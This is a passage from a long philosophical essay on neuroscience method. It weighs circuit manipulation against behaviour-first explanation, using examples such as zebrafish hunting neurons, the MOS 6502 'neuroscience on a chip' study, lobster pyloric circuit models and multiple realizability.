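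A recording cannot show whether such neurons start the hunt or are just active at the same time, so the team controlled them with optogenetics, in which researchers give chosen neurons a gene for a light-sensitive protein. *Advancing Neuroscience and Therapy* describes how the most common of these proteins work. Channelrhodopsin-2 opens channels in the cell membrane under blue light, which makes the neuron fire. A halorhodopsin shifts the cell's voltage in the opposite direction under yellow light, which stops the neuron from firing. Researchers often use a virus to carry the gene into the brain. *Design considerations for optogenetic applications of soft micro-LED-based device systems* explains that they can also add a promoter, a piece of DNA that lets only certain types of cell use the gene.

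Antinucci and colleagues instead injected the gene into fish embryos at the one-cell stage, so that only scattered neurons used it. To test whether the pretectal neurons were sufficient to start a hunt, they shone light on just one of them, and the fish turned its eyes inward and swam as if chasing something. To test whether the neurons were necessary, they destroyed them with a laser, and the fish became worse at catching live prey. Stimulating part of the tectum can also set off hunting, but it no longer did so once these neurons were gone. The team proposed that the neurons start the hunt after the fish has detected prey.

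### What "necessary" and "sufficient" leave out

In logic, if X is necessary and sufficient for Y, then Y never happens without X and always happens with it. No experiment on a brain shows this. The zebrafish that lost their pretectal neurons could still hunt, though badly. The neuron that set off a hunt could do so only because the rest of the brain and the muscles were working and the fish was in water. Gomez-Marin borrows an example from the philosopher Ernest Nagel, in which Mrs Smith turns a switch and the lights go on. Turning the switch is enough only if many other conditions hold, most of which she could not list. Gomez-Marin would like neuroscientists to call a circuit "relatively" sufficient and "contingently" necessary.

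Experimenters can easily misname a circuit if they ignore the conditions they tested it in. In *GABAergic basal forebrain projections to the periaqueductal gray promote food consumption*, researchers stimulated neurons near the base of the forebrain in well-fed mice. When there was a live cricket in the enclosure, the mice hunted more and attacked sooner. This is good evidence that the neurons promote hunting when a mouse has something to hunt, but they also promote eating. *Neurocircuitry of Predatory Hunting* raises a similar problem about the amygdala, a region involved in both defence and appetite. Activating neurons there makes mice attack insects and artificial prey, but nobody has established whether the same neurons make mice eat. An experimenter who tested only hunting or only feeding would name the neurons after that behaviour. Gomez-Marin complains that the method mostly shows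 whether a behaviour occurs, and little about its structure.

Gomez-Marin also asks for whom the condition is sufficient. An experimenter who makes a cat chase a mouse by activating a circuit with light has learned that this is enough for an experimenter to start a chase. In an ordinary chase, something else activates the circuit, and many other processes shape what follows. He says that the manipulation reproduces the behaviour in a particular setting, and that we still need to learn how the behaviour normally comes about. The zebrafish result supports him in one respect. A single neuron cannot by itself produce the turns, approaches and final lunge of a hunt, so most of the explanation must lie in the circuits that it activates.

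Redundancy can also mislead researchers. If two circuits can do the same job, a researcher who silences one may see no change and conclude that it does nothing. *Methods matter* gives an example from eye movements in primates. Stimulating either an area in the frontal cortex or one in the midbrain makes the eyes jump to a new position. Animals that permanently lose one of these areas soon recover, but those that lose both have lasting trouble.

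The brain can also compensate within moments. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* describes an experiment in which researchers silenced hippocampal cells that had been active in a place where animals received cocaine. Other cells, quiet until then, became active, and the animals lost their preference for the place. Crediting the whole change to the silenced cells would overlook the newly active ones. Danbee Kim, who wrote *Does modern neuroscience really help us understand behavior?* with Gonçalo Lopes, points out that a nervous system changes itself while experimenters manipulate it.

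### Verbs that fill a gap

Researchers who have shown that a circuit affects a behaviour often add that it "mediates", "underlies", "regulates" or "plays a role in" the behaviour. Krakauer and colleagues, following the philosopher Carl Craver, call these filler terms. The added sentence sounds like an explanation but only repeats the experimental result. Gomez-Marin remarks that, in this way of speaking, gravity "mediates" a mouse's escape from a cat. Krakauer and colleagues think researchers use such verbs because they sense that another kind of understanding is missing.

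A vague verb does little harm when the researchers also describe what the circuit does. Antinucci and colleagues put "control" in their title, but they also claim that the pretectal neurons act after prey detection and before movement. If stimulating the tectum had still set off hunting after they destroyed those neurons, that claim would have been in doubt, and they would have had to look for another route. The vaguer claim that "the pretectum mediates hunting" would have been consistent with either result, because it would be true whether the pretectum detected prey, started the chase or kept the fish awake.

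### When a silenced area was not needed

*Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (Otchy, Wolff and colleagues, 2015) provides the best evidence that manipulations can mislead. The researchers trained rats to press a lever twice, about 700 milliseconds apart, for water. Each rat developed its own precise sequence of paw movements. The researchers then injected muscimol, a drug that temporarily silences neurons, into the motor cortex on the side that controls the rat's preferred paw. All five rats became much worse at the task, which by the usual reasoning would mean that motor cortex is necessary for the skill.

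According to Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior*, Bence Ölveczky, who led the research, accidentally damaged one rat's motor cortex during an injection. He then destroyed that part of it with a toxin to see whether permanent loss had the same effect. Ten days later, the rat pressed the lever correctly, although it had not practised since. Other rats with permanent damage also kept the skill. But activating motor cortex with light disrupted the skill, even though the activation was too weak to move a resting rat.

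Nobody had traced the rat's circuit for this skill, so the team looked for the cause in zebra finches, whose song circuits are much better known. An area called Nif sends signals to another called HVC, which is thought to set the timing of the song. When the team silenced Nif with muscimol, the birds sang within about 20 minutes, but their songs had lost their usual structure and resembled the babbling of young birds. When the team destroyed Nif instead, the birds sang almost normally when they started again two days later.

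To see what happened during those two days, the team destroyed Nif on one side of the brain while recording from HVC. In the four birds that lost more than 80% of Nif on that side, HVC activity dropped immediately, and some of the first songs were badly degraded. HVC's resting activity recovered over several hours. The song was back to normal by the second day, and by the third, HVC's activity during singing differed from its earlier pattern by no more than ordinary drift in the recordings. The loss of Nif had temporarily disabled HVC, which the birds did need for singing.

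Otchy and colleagues distinguish between instructive and permissive circuits. An instructive circuit supplies information or computation that the behaviour needs and that is not available elsewhere. A permissive circuit only has to be active, because silencing it suddenly disrupts the circuits that produce the behaviour. Silencing either kind can stop a behaviour, so this usual test of whether a circuit is necessary cannot tell them apart. Ölveczky told Scientific American that techniques such as optogenetics may show that a circuit can perform a function, without showing that it normally does.

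Permanent damage does not always show whether a brain area is involved in a behaviour. *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* notes that when an animal recovers from a lesion, either the lost area was never directly involved or another area has taken over. Otchy and colleagues had good reason to reject the second explanation because their rats had no chance to relearn the task, but researchers seldom have that reassurance. In *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics*, a team permanently muted many of the inhibitory neurons in HVC itself. The birds' song was disrupted for 30 to 90 days, so those neurons clearly mattered. The song then returned almost to its original form, although some of the activity in HVC stayed abnormal.

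Both kinds of experiment also have practical problems. *A robust role for motor cortex* explains that surgeons can cut fibres that only pass through the target. *What can we learn from inactivation studies?* says that researchers studying auditory cortex may underestimate what the target does if they leave part of it intact, and overestimate it if their method spreads beyond the target. Even optogenetic silencing is hard to confine to one circuit. *The roles of rat medial prefrontal and orbitofrontal cortices in relapse* cites an experiment on rat motor cortex in which it affected more neurons than carried the light-sensitive protein, probably because the effect spread to downstream cells.

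### Neuroscience on a chip with a known design

Nobody can check conclusions about a brain against a blueprint. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) therefore tried the methods of neuroscience on a processor that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502. It was used in early home computers and, in a nearly identical version, in an Atari games console. Other researchers had photographed the chip and worked out how its 3,510 main transistors connect, in enough detail to simulate every one of them. As "behaviours", Jonas and Kording used the first ten seconds of *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, with nobody playing because the simulation was too slow.

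Computing students learn how such a chip works. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, perhaps by adding two numbers held in small stores called registers, then fetches the next instruction. The part that adds is made of simpler adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. An analysis would succeed if it led towards this description.

Jonas and Kording intervened in the chip in only one of their analyses, and studied its wiring or activity in the others. To test which transistors were necessary, they disabled each one in turn by forcing it to stay on, and checked whether each game still drew its first picture. All three games needed 1,560 of the transistors, while 200 were needed for only two games, 186 for only one, and 1,565 for none. The transistors needed for only one game do simple jobs such as helping to add numbers, and that game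 happened to depend on them during the ten seconds tested, so it would be a mistake to call any of them *Donkey Kong* transistors.

| Method | What it found | How this compares with the known design |
|---|---|---|
| Sort transistors by their connections | Several apparent types, including some that store information | There is only one physical type of transistor |
| Compare each transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors strongly "tuned" to brightness | The tuned examples have no direct connection with brightness |
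| Look for transistors that switch together | Pairs almost independent, but larger groups clearly coordinated | Very simple interactions produced a pattern much like the brain's |
| Average the activity in each region | Rhythms that resemble brain waves | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Test whether one region's activity predicts another's | Several influences between regions | Some were real, one was false, and the method missed an obvious one |
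| Reduce all the activity to six patterns | Patterns that follow the chip's clock and its reading and writing of memory | Both signals are real, but say little about how the chip processes information |

Several of these results would look respectable in a paper about the brain, and some were true, but none revealed the processor's cycle of fetching, decoding and carrying out instructions.

Krakauer and colleagues blame the failure on the lack of any theory of the behaviour. They regard ten seconds of a game that nobody is playing as a fragment of activity. They think researchers would have failed even with a complete record of a real game and better analysis, because they would not have known which of countless patterns to pursue. An engineer who wanted to copy the machine would begin with the game. She might study how objects move on the screen, how the score changes and how the machine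 responds to the joystick, and then ask how the chip produces this behaviour.

This argument is only partly convincing. The rules of *Donkey Kong* are in the program, and the same chip runs *Space Invaders* with a different program. Someone who studied the game would learn a lot about the program but rather little about the processor, which fetches and decodes instructions the same way whatever the game. The theory that Jonas and Kording say they lacked was about computing. They write that they could have looked for an adder if they had known that processors contain them. Their failure does show that researchers need a hypothesis to interpret data, but that hypothesis need not come from studying behaviour.

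A defender of the methods can reply that the chip is a poor stand-in for a brain. Jonas and Kording themselves list many differences, including that brains work in parallel, that they evolved, and that a typical neuron has far more inputs than a transistor. They also accept that a large mammalian brain is much more specialised than the chip, which weakens what the chip can teach us about lesion studies. A general-purpose processor uses the same parts for every task, so it is especially unlikely to have a separate part for each behaviour. But other differences should have made the chip easier to understand. It is small, its parts never behave randomly, and the researchers could observe or change anything in it.

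The methods were also fairly crude. Jonas and Kording say they were checking the "naïve" use of standard tools. They suggest analyses that search explicitly for hierarchy, and experiments that control exactly which instructions the chip is running. They disabled transistors, but never tried to trigger a function by activating a circuit. So the study is a serious warning about gathering data and hoping an explanation will emerge, but it is weaker evidence against a series of interventions that each test a guess based on the previous result.

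The scale of an intervention also matters. Brown (2014), in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, imagines a neuropsychologist who examines a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows. She finds that all the computers with no picture have damaged video cards, and concludes that the card is necessary for the display. She is right, and her finding would help someone repair the computer, but Brown objects that she still does not know how the computer works.

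### Mirror neurons

Researchers can make a different mistake when they use recordings to attribute a mental ability to an animal. Mirror neurons, first found in the premotor cortex of monkeys, fire both when a monkey performs an action with a certain goal and when it sees another individual do so. Many researchers took this to mean that the monkey understands the other's intention. They argued that because the neurons signal the monkey's own intention when it acts, the same activity must signal the other's intention when it watches.

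Krakauer and colleagues object that these experiments included no separate behavioural test of whether the monkey understood anything. The researchers used the actions to make the neurons fire, then treated their interpretation, that the monkey understood the actions, as if they had observed it. But a neuron might fire at the sight of a grasp because the monkey is preparing a grasp of its own, or because it has often seen its own hand do the same thing. Testing for understanding would require a task in which a monkey that understood the other's purpose would behave differently from one that only recognised the movement. Krakauer and colleagues say that tests of action understanding in patients do not support the mirror-neuron account.

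This case strongly supports starting from behaviour, because more recording could not replace the missing behavioural test. But even if monkeys passed that test, researchers would still need to disturb the mirror neurons to learn whether the monkeys were relying on them.

### The case for intervention

Gomez-Marin argues that "to intervene is not to explain", and quotes the philosopher Peter Machamer, who wrote that controlling is not explaining at all. James Woodward's 2003 book *Making Things Happen* makes the best-known case for the opposite view. Woodward says that one thing causes another if, in at least some circumstances, intervening to change the first would change the second. For him, explaining an outcome means showing what it depends on, so that we can say how it would have differed if those things had been different.

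If Woodward is right, some of the objections are much weaker. A circuit's effect depends on conditions, as does the effect of a light switch or almost any cause in biology. Researchers should find out how widely the result holds, but a cause does not have to work in all circumstances to explain something. Woodward's account also gives a reason to take redundancy seriously without giving up on intervention. If silencing either of two areas has little effect but silencing both has a large one, researchers have learned something about how the areas work together.

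Interventionists can also point out that Otchy and colleagues exposed the misleading results of sudden silencing by making a second intervention and recording its effects downstream. Studying lever-pressing alone could not have shown that a trained rat can perform the task without its motor cortex. The team then built a model that produces behaviour, as Gomez-Marin recommends. In their simulation, HVC was a chain of neurons that lost its input from Nif and gradually adjusted its own excitability. The model predicted that songs would at first run slowly and often stop early, and then recover, which is what happened in the birds.

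Benjamin Bell, a neuroscientist who responded to the essay by Kim and Lopes, said that in his experience researchers often study a behaviour carefully before they disturb the brain. He said that nearly all sleep research works this way.

The practical argument for starting from neural mechanisms is the hardest to dismiss. People with Parkinson's disease lose cells that produce dopamine, a chemical signal in the brain, and their movements become slow. Medication that raises dopamine partly reverses the slowness for a time. Krakauer and colleagues use this case to show the limits of causal knowledge, because knowing that a lack of dopamine makes people slow does not tell us why it does. Behavioural experiments suggest that patients have lost some of the implicit motivation to move fast, as if speed were no longer worth the effort. Later experiments in mice identified cells whose activity rises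 and falls with the vigour of movement, and silencing those cells made the mice less vigorous. The behavioural account makes sense of these findings in a way that "dopamine loss causes slowness" does not. But the drug helps patients whether or not anyone has that account, and they would be disappointed by a science that explained their slowness without relieving it.

On Woodward's account, though, an explanation is better the more questions it lets us answer about what would happen if things were different, and turning a circuit fully on or off lets us answer very few. It doesn't show what the circuit computes, what normally activates it, or how the behaviour would change if the activity came earlier or were half as strong. The critics are right that a study should rarely end with a claim of necessity and sufficiency. But they go too far when they treat the result as showing only that we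 can control the behaviour. If we know that a hunt depends on certain pretectal neurons, and that the tectum acts through them, we already know part of how the hunt begins.

Woodward's account does not require interventions to be on neurons. An experimenter can change how hungry the fish is, how fast the prey moves or how much effort a movement takes, and each change can reveal something the behaviour depends on. Accepting that interventions explain behaviour therefore does not settle whether to start with the fish's behaviour or with the neurons in its pretectum.

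## Does it matter that different circuits can produce the same behaviour?

Suppose that a second species of fish hunted just as zebrafish do, but that its hunts began in some other part of the brain. What Antinucci and colleagues found in the pretectum would still be true of zebrafish, but it would not explain what the two species have in common. Philosophers call this multiple realizability, the possibility that physically different mechanisms produce one function or behaviour. It gives behaviour-first researchers an argument that would stand even if every experiment on neurons were flawless:

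1. Different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour.
2. A description of one of these mechanisms does not capture what the cases share.
3. A general explanation of the behaviour has to capture what the cases share.
4. So the general explanation must lie at a higher level than any one mechanism.

Whether different mechanisms produce the same behaviour is a factual question. Some of the best evidence comes from lobsters, crabs and sea slugs, which have small circuits of neurons that researchers can identify individually.

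### Twenty million versions of a lobster circuit

A cluster of neurons in the lobster drives its stomach muscles with a pattern called the pyloric rhythm. The pacemaker neurons fire a burst first, followed by a neuron called LP and then a group called PY. The pacemakers inhibit the other neurons, which fire as they rebound from the inhibition.

Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) reduced this circuit to three model neurons joined by seven synapses. They used five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY, each with its own mixture of ion channels. They gave each synapse five or six possible strengths, from zero to 100 nanosiemens (a unit of electrical conductance), enough to hold the receiving neuron's voltage almost fixed. They then simulated all 20,250,000 combinations.

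The neurons fired in the right order in 4,047,375 of the models, or 20%. Firing order alone is a loose standard, so the team also measured 15 features of the rhythm, such as the length of the cycle and of each burst, in recordings from 99 lobsters. A model passed only if every feature was within two standard deviations of the lobsters' average. This left 452,516 models, or 2.2% of the total.

The models that passed had little else in common. They included all 150 possible combinations of the three neurons, and six of the seven synapses could be anything from absent to as strong as the team had allowed. The seventh, from LP to PY, was stronger than 3 nanosiemens in only 0.1% of the successful models, and it is also weak in real lobsters. In one pair of models with almost identical rhythms, every conductance that the team compared differed at least threefold.

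Nearly 98% of the models failed the stricter test, so not every circuit can produce the behaviour. Most synapses have no single correct strength, but each one's strength has to suit the rest of the circuit.

A simulation can show that many circuits would work without showing that animals have them. Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, question whether a database of models can settle how much real circuits vary. *Synaptic Strengths Dominate Phasing of Motor Circuit*, a modelling study of the neurons that drive the leech's heart, is a counterexample of sorts. It reproduced the differing rhythms of six leeches with one set of ion-channel properties, as long as the synapses were close to the strengths measured in each animal. The leeches may have differed in their ion channels, but such differences were not needed to produce their different rhythms.

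Recordings from real crustaceans show variation, though less than the models allow. *Differential resilience to perturbation of circuits with similar performance* (Marder, 2018) reports that many of the properties important to this circuit vary two- to sixfold. Marder concludes that each animal has found its own way to produce a "good enough" rhythm.

### Two sea slugs that swim alike

Sakurai and Katz (2017), in *Artificial Synaptic Rewiring Demonstrates that Distinct Neural Circuit Configurations Underlie Homologous Behaviors*, compared two species of sea slug, the hooded nudibranch and the giant nudibranch. Both swim by bending left and right in turn, and the behaviour is homologous, meaning that they share it through common ancestry. But the neurons that produce it are connected differently in the two species.

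Innovations Report's *Georgia State neuroscientists rewire brain of 1 species* describes how researchers tested whether the difference in wiring between two species mattered. When they blocked some of the giant nudibranch's connections with the poison curare, its brain stopped producing the swimming pattern. They then used electrodes to create artificial connections copied from the hooded nudibranch, and the left-right rhythm returned. This is better evidence than a comparison of two wiring diagrams, because it shows that the giant nudibranch's rhythm depends on the blocked connections and that the other species' wiring can replace them. Owls and gerbils, which locate sounds with different circuits, are a more familiar example.

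### Putnam, Fodor and the emergency call

The philosophical argument began with the example of pain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*, Hilary Putnam used this example in 1967 against the theory that every kind of mental state is identical to one kind of brain state. Mammals, reptiles and octopuses all seem able to feel pain. If the theory were true, they would all have to be in the same physical and chemical state whenever they felt pain, as would any robot that could feel it. Putnam thought it almost certain that they don't share such a state.

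In 1974 Jerry Fodor extended the argument from states to laws. Suppose psychologists discover that P leads to Q, and that P can be any of several physical states, each of which leads to a different physical version of Q. A physical science could describe each route, but to replace the psychological law it would have to join them all with "or". Fodor denied that the resulting long list would be a law.

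The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn gave the example of a pedestrian in the United States who sees a car crash, takes out a phone and presses 9 and then 1. Anyone who knows the American emergency number can predict that the next key will be another 1. People learn the number in many ways, see different crashes and press the keys with different movements, so the neural events vary from one caller to the next. Someone who described only one caller's neurons and muscles would miss the generalisation that covers all the callers.

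### Are these really different ways of doing the same thing?

Bechtel and Mundale (1997), in *Multiple Realizability Revisited*, suspect that philosophers have created the puzzle by describing minds coarsely and brains finely. Humans and octopuses are both "hungry" only if we ignore what they eat, how they look for it and when. If we ignored as much detail about their brains, we might call their brain states the same too. We would find differences in both hunger and brain states if we described them in detail. Neuroscientists already compare brains across species this coarsely. When Korbinian Brodmann mapped the cerebral cortex in the early twentieth century, he drew on 55 species and used the same numbers for matching areas. Researchers still study macaques to learn about human vision, which makes sense only if the two brains work in related ways.

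It is fairly clear how to describe a mental ability more finely, for example by moving from "vision" to "colour vision". The blog post *What is “the grain problem”?* asks what the equivalent series of finer descriptions would be for parts of the brain, and there is no obvious answer.

The lobster models test Bechtel and Mundale's suspicion, because Prinz and colleagues could describe the rhythm as finely as they liked. They picked a fast, a medium and a slow model, then searched for others within 10% of each on all 15 features. They found 534, 633 and 207 respectively, and most of the synapses still varied over the full range. A coarse description of the rhythm therefore cannot account for the variety. Bechtel and Mundale could still describe the circuits more coarsely and count them as one mechanism with many possible settings, since all the models consist of the same three kinds of neuron,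 which inhibit one another and rebound.

Whether that is right depends on which differences count. Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro propose that two mechanisms are different realizations only if they do the same thing in relevantly different ways, and those differences contribute to what they both do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains this rule with Shapiro's example of corkscrews. A steel corkscrew and an aluminium one differ physically, but they pull corks in the same way, so they are not two realizations of a corkscrew.

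This rule excludes some famous cases. Researchers rerouted the visual input of developing ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing. The ferrets could still see, but less well than other ferrets, so Polger and Shapiro say the different wiring explains a difference in vision and is not another way of producing the same vision.

The lobster models are harder to exclude. If one synapse is weak and something else in the circuit makes up for it, both differences help keep the rhythm the same. The philosopher Ken Aizawa calls these compensatory differences and counts them as multiple realization. Mazviita Chirimuuta objects that Polger and Shapiro's strictest condition would probably rule out many cases in which a living system maintains a function despite changes in its parts, and so would miss something important about organisms. The sea slugs seem to pass even a strict test,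 because the rhythm depends on the connections that differ. So the argument's factual premise holds for some behaviours, although this is much less than Putnam claimed about minds in general.

### Can such a mixed category support laws?

Jaegwon Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, argued that mental kinds are "disqualified as proper scientific kinds" if the mechanisms behind each one really are so different. Scientific kinds should group things by what they can cause, and each instance of a mental state can cause only what its physical mechanism can. If the mechanisms have little in common, a discovery about some instances gives us no reason to expect the same of the rest. Kim concluded that each type of physical structure needs a separate reduction. McClamrock, in *Emergence Unscathed*, rejects Kim's argument against mental kinds, but Colin Klein gives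 a good example of the problem Kim had in mind. Materials scientists call both steel and glass "brittle", yet little of what they learn about brittle steel applies to brittle glass.

Experiments on crabs suggest that Kim's conclusion is too strong. As a crab gets warmer, its pyloric rhythm speeds up, but the neurons keep the same relative timing over a range of tolerable temperatures, according to the review *How can motor systems retain performance over a wide temperature range*. The rhythm shows this regularity even though its underlying properties vary severalfold between animals. The regularity is also surprising because one would expect the processes inside neurons to produce delays of fixed length rather than delays that scale with the cycle.

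The regularity has limits. *Thermal acclimation and habitat-dependent differences in temperature robustness* compared two crab species and found that timing changed with temperature differently in each. Kim is right that researchers cannot assume a finding will carry over from one mechanism to another, but they can test whether it does.

Even if one mechanism does not capture what the cases share, the general explanation may lie at a lower level rather than a higher one. Bickle points out that fruit flies, sea slugs and mice have very different brains but all use a chemical pathway involving CREB to form long-term memories. Aizawa replies that the proteins in this pathway also differ between species, so how much the species share even at this level is disputed.

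The shared feature can also be a fairly abstract fact about neurons. The two sea slugs that Sakurai and Katz compared are wired differently, but in both species the neurons that produce swimming on each side of the brain inhibit their counterparts on the other side. This helps to explain why the animals bend left and right in turn, but nobody could have learned it by watching them swim. The argument shows that a general explanation has to leave out some details of each circuit, but not that it has to leave out neurons.

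### How much detail should an explanation include?

In Putnam's best-known illustration, a square peg slightly less than an inch wide passes through a square hole one inch across but not through a round hole one inch across. Putnam says that the shapes and sizes explain this, and that a list of the particles in the peg and the board would be a terrible explanation, if it were one at all. Sober (1999), in *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism*, replies that the particles do explain it, in more detail than Putnam wants. Sober thinks that science needs both the breadth of general explanations and the depth of detailed ones, and that choosing between two true explanations is a matter of taste.

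Sober's own example shows what the general explanation can leave out. Suppose that cigarette smoke always contains one of two carcinogens, A₁ or A₂. A smoker's risk of lung cancer is then an average of two risks:

Pr(cancer | smoking) = Pr(cancer | A₁) × Pr(A₁ | smoking) + Pr(cancer | A₂) × Pr(A₂ | smoking)

To use invented numbers, if half of smokers inhale A₁, which carries a 30% risk, and the other half inhale A₂, which carries a 10% risk, the risk for smokers as a group is 20%. But once we know which carcinogen a smoker inhaled, their risk is either 30% or 10%. The two chemicals might also cause different tumours that need different treatments, and a doctor would want to know that.

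Ross (2020), in *Multiple Realizability from a Causal Perspective*, argues that this is not only a matter of taste. Sober asks why one person got cancer, whereas Putnam and Fodor were asking about whole classes of cases. If we ask why people in general get lung cancer, A₁ explains too little, because removing it would leave all the cases that A₂ causes. Stopping people from smoking would prevent nearly all cases. Ross also discusses a pigeon that has learned to peck at anything red. If it pecks at a scarlet target, saying that scarlet made it peck is misleading, because it would also have pecked at a crimson one.

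Ross, building on Woodward's account, argues that the question we ask determines how much detail belongs in the answer. This is a better defence of higher-level explanation than Putnam's because it gives an objective reason to prefer the broader cause when we want to explain the broader outcome. But Ross doesn't give higher levels general priority, and says the cause that matters may be at a high, middle or low level, depending on the case.

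### One circuit, several behaviours

The same circuit can also produce different behaviours. Ashaber, Tomina and colleagues (2021) explain in *Anatomy and activity patterns in a multifunctional motor neuron* that the medicinal leech's motor neuron DE-3 plays very different roles when the animal swims, crawls or bends away from a touch. Its connections stay the same throughout. In an earlier experiment, reported in *A double-sided microscope to realize whole-ganglion imaging of membrane potential*, researchers removed the nerve cords of six leeches and stimulated them in different places. Each cord produced the patterns for all three behaviours.

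Evolution has reused neurons in a similar way. The sea slug *Tritonia* crawls along the sea floor and swims only to escape predators, while its relative *Clione* swims almost constantly by beating a pair of wing-like flaps. *A review of the circuit-level and cellular mechanisms contributing to locomotor acceleration* notes that some of the neurons involved descend from the same ancestral neurons but now have different roles.

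We therefore cannot work out what an animal is doing from its wiring diagram alone, just as Jonas and Kording could not work out which game their chip was running from its diagram. This supports the case for studying behaviour alongside anatomy. It is less of a problem for mechanism-first researchers than it may seem, because they can record neural activity as well as map connections. A leech's neurons, for example, are active in different patterns when it swims and when it crawls, even though their connections are the same.

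### The same behaviour until something goes wrong

The strongest reason to care which circuit an animal has is that circuits that work equally well in ordinary conditions may fail in different ones. Sakurai, Tamvacakis and Katz (2014) showed this in *Hidden synaptic differences in a neural circuit underlie differential behavioral susceptibility*. They studied *Tritonia*, which escapes by swimming, repeatedly flexing its whole body. They cut a bundle of nerve fibres connecting the two sides of the brain in 11 animals and gave another 11 a sham operation. The two groups swam about equally well before the operation. Afterwards, some of the animals with the cut could hardly swim, while others were nearly normal. The coefficient of variation, which measures how much the animals differ relative to their average, rose from 0.21 to 0.64 in the cut group and stayed fairly constant in the sham group.

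The team traced the difference to a neuron, VSI, which has a long fibre running through that bundle. In some animals its impulses start at the far end of the fibre, on the other side of the brain, so these animals depend on the connection the researchers cut. In others the impulses start on the near side. An inhibitory synapse from another neuron, C2, determines where they start. In one isolated brain, blocking the bundle reduced VSI's bursts from six to two. In another, where the impulses had already been starting on the near side, it reduced them from six to five.

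The team then used a computer-controlled electrode to imitate a stronger or weaker inhibitory synapse. This changed how badly the block disrupted the swimming rhythm, but had no effect on the rhythm in an intact brain. The strength of the synapse was therefore a cause of the vulnerability. Sakurai and colleagues suggest that such hidden differences may be one reason why people recover so differently from strokes and head injuries. That is plausible, but an experiment on sea slugs is not enough to establish it.

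Heat has a similar effect on crabs. Marder reports that their rhythms cope well with large changes in temperature, acidity and potassium, but that extreme changes make them "crash", and the crashes reveal differences between the animals' circuits. In *Hemigrapsus sanguineus*, one of the two species in the later comparison, the rhythm stayed regular over a wide range of temperatures but stopped when the team made the circuit hot or cold enough.

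These results show that two circuits produce the same behaviour only under certain conditions, and each condition we add is likely to leave fewer circuits that qualify. For example, real lobsters release chemicals that alter the pyloric rhythm. Prinz and colleagues noted that fewer of their half a million successful model circuits might work if they also had to respond properly to those chemicals.

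A behaviour-first researcher could answer that heating a crab is also a behavioural test. If two crabs respond differently to heat, their behaviour was never quite the same, and someone could have discovered this without recording from a neuron. That is correct, but the researcher would have to think of the right test, and could learn which sea slugs cannot cope with a severed connection only by severing it. Sakurai and colleagues could make a prediction while the connection was intact, by recording where VSI's impulses began. A researcher can reasonably ignore the strength of one inhibitory synapse to explain why *Tritonia* flexes its body when a predator touches it, but not to predict which animal will still escape after an injury.

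## Are there general principles of behaviour that hold across species and substrates?

When several circuits can produce the same behaviour, an explanation that covers them all has to be more general than a description of one circuit. Richard Dawkins thought it should contain principles. In a 1976 passage that Gomez-Marin quotes, Dawkins imagined "the neurophysiologist's nirvana", a complete wiring diagram of a species' nervous system with a record of the nerve impulses during each behaviour. He did not think this would count as understanding, because nobody could hold so much detail in their head. The principles he hoped for were like those of genetics, which biologists had inferred from outside evidence long before they thought seriously about the molecular structure of the gene.

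### How far the comparison with genetics goes

Gregor Mendel's laws are the best example for Dawkins. In 1866 Mendel reported crossing round-seeded peas with wrinkled-seeded ones. All the offspring had round seeds, but when he bred from those, wrinkled seeds reappeared. He counted 5,474 round seeds and 1,850 wrinkled, close to three to one. Mendel supposed that each plant carries two factors for seed shape and passes on one at random, and that a single "round" factor is enough to make a seed round. A quarter of the seeds should then receive two "wrinkled" factors. He did not know what the factors were made of, and his explanation did not depend on knowing.

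Mendel also concluded that plants pass on the factors for different traits independently, but this has exceptions. In the early 1900s William Bateson, Edith Saunders and Reginald Punnett crossed sweet peas that differed in flower colour and pollen shape. In one set of 6,952 plants, 1,338 had both red flowers and round pollen, whereas independent inheritance would have given about 435. Bateson and Punnett never explained the excess satisfactorily. In 1911 Thomas Hunt Morgan, who bred fruit flies, proposed that genes on the same chromosome tend to be inherited together. Such genes sometimes separate because paired chromosomes exchange segments, but this happens less often when the genes lie close together.

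This history partly supports Dawkins. Mendel discovered that inheritance comes in separate units without knowing what the units were, and Morgan explained the exceptions without knowing about DNA. But Morgan needed to know about chromosomes, which biologists had been studying under microscopes for decades. In 1913 his student Alfred Sturtevant went back to breeding experiments and worked out the order of six genes along a fly's chromosome just by counting offspring. So the principles came first, a physical structure explained where they failed, and the corrected principles guided further experiments. Mendel's laws also predicted exact numbers, and without those nobody would have noticed that the sweet peas didn't follow them.

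### Hull's system

Psychologists had already attempted something much more ambitious than Dawkins had in mind. In *Principles of Behavior* (1943), Clark Hull set out 16 postulates from which he hoped to derive the behaviour of mammals in general. At the centre was an equation for how strongly an animal tends to make a response:

reaction potential = habit strength × drive

Habit strength grew towards a ceiling with each rewarded trial, and drive came from needs such as hunger. A well-trained rat with no drive would therefore do nothing.

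Some experimental results conflicted with Hull's theory. Hull at first assumed that the size of a reward affected the ceiling on habit strength, so changing the reward should alter behaviour gradually. But Leo Crespi had reported in 1942 that rats switched from a large food reward to a small one quickly slowed down, and ran even more slowly than rats that had only ever had the small one. Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik had found in 1930 that rats that explored a maze for ten days without finding food soon caught up with rats that had been rewarded from the start, once food was introduced. They had evidently learned the layout without any reward. Hull responded by adding a separate term for incentive, and later added more terms. In 1954 Sigmund Koch argued in a long critique that many of Hull's quantities had no secure connection to anything an experimenter could measure.

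Mendel's factors were hidden, like many of the quantities in Hull's system, but they led to a ratio that anyone could check by counting seeds. When a result contradicted Hull's prediction, an experimenter could usually adjust one of several hidden quantities to fit it. The regularities that have lasted are narrower than Hull's, and most began as a relation between things researchers could count or weigh.

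### Weber's law

Suppose that someone can only just tell a 41-gram weight from a 40-gram one. With an 80-gram weight, the same person will need a difference of about 2 grams. The smallest change that people notice is roughly a constant fraction of what they started with:

ΔI / I = k

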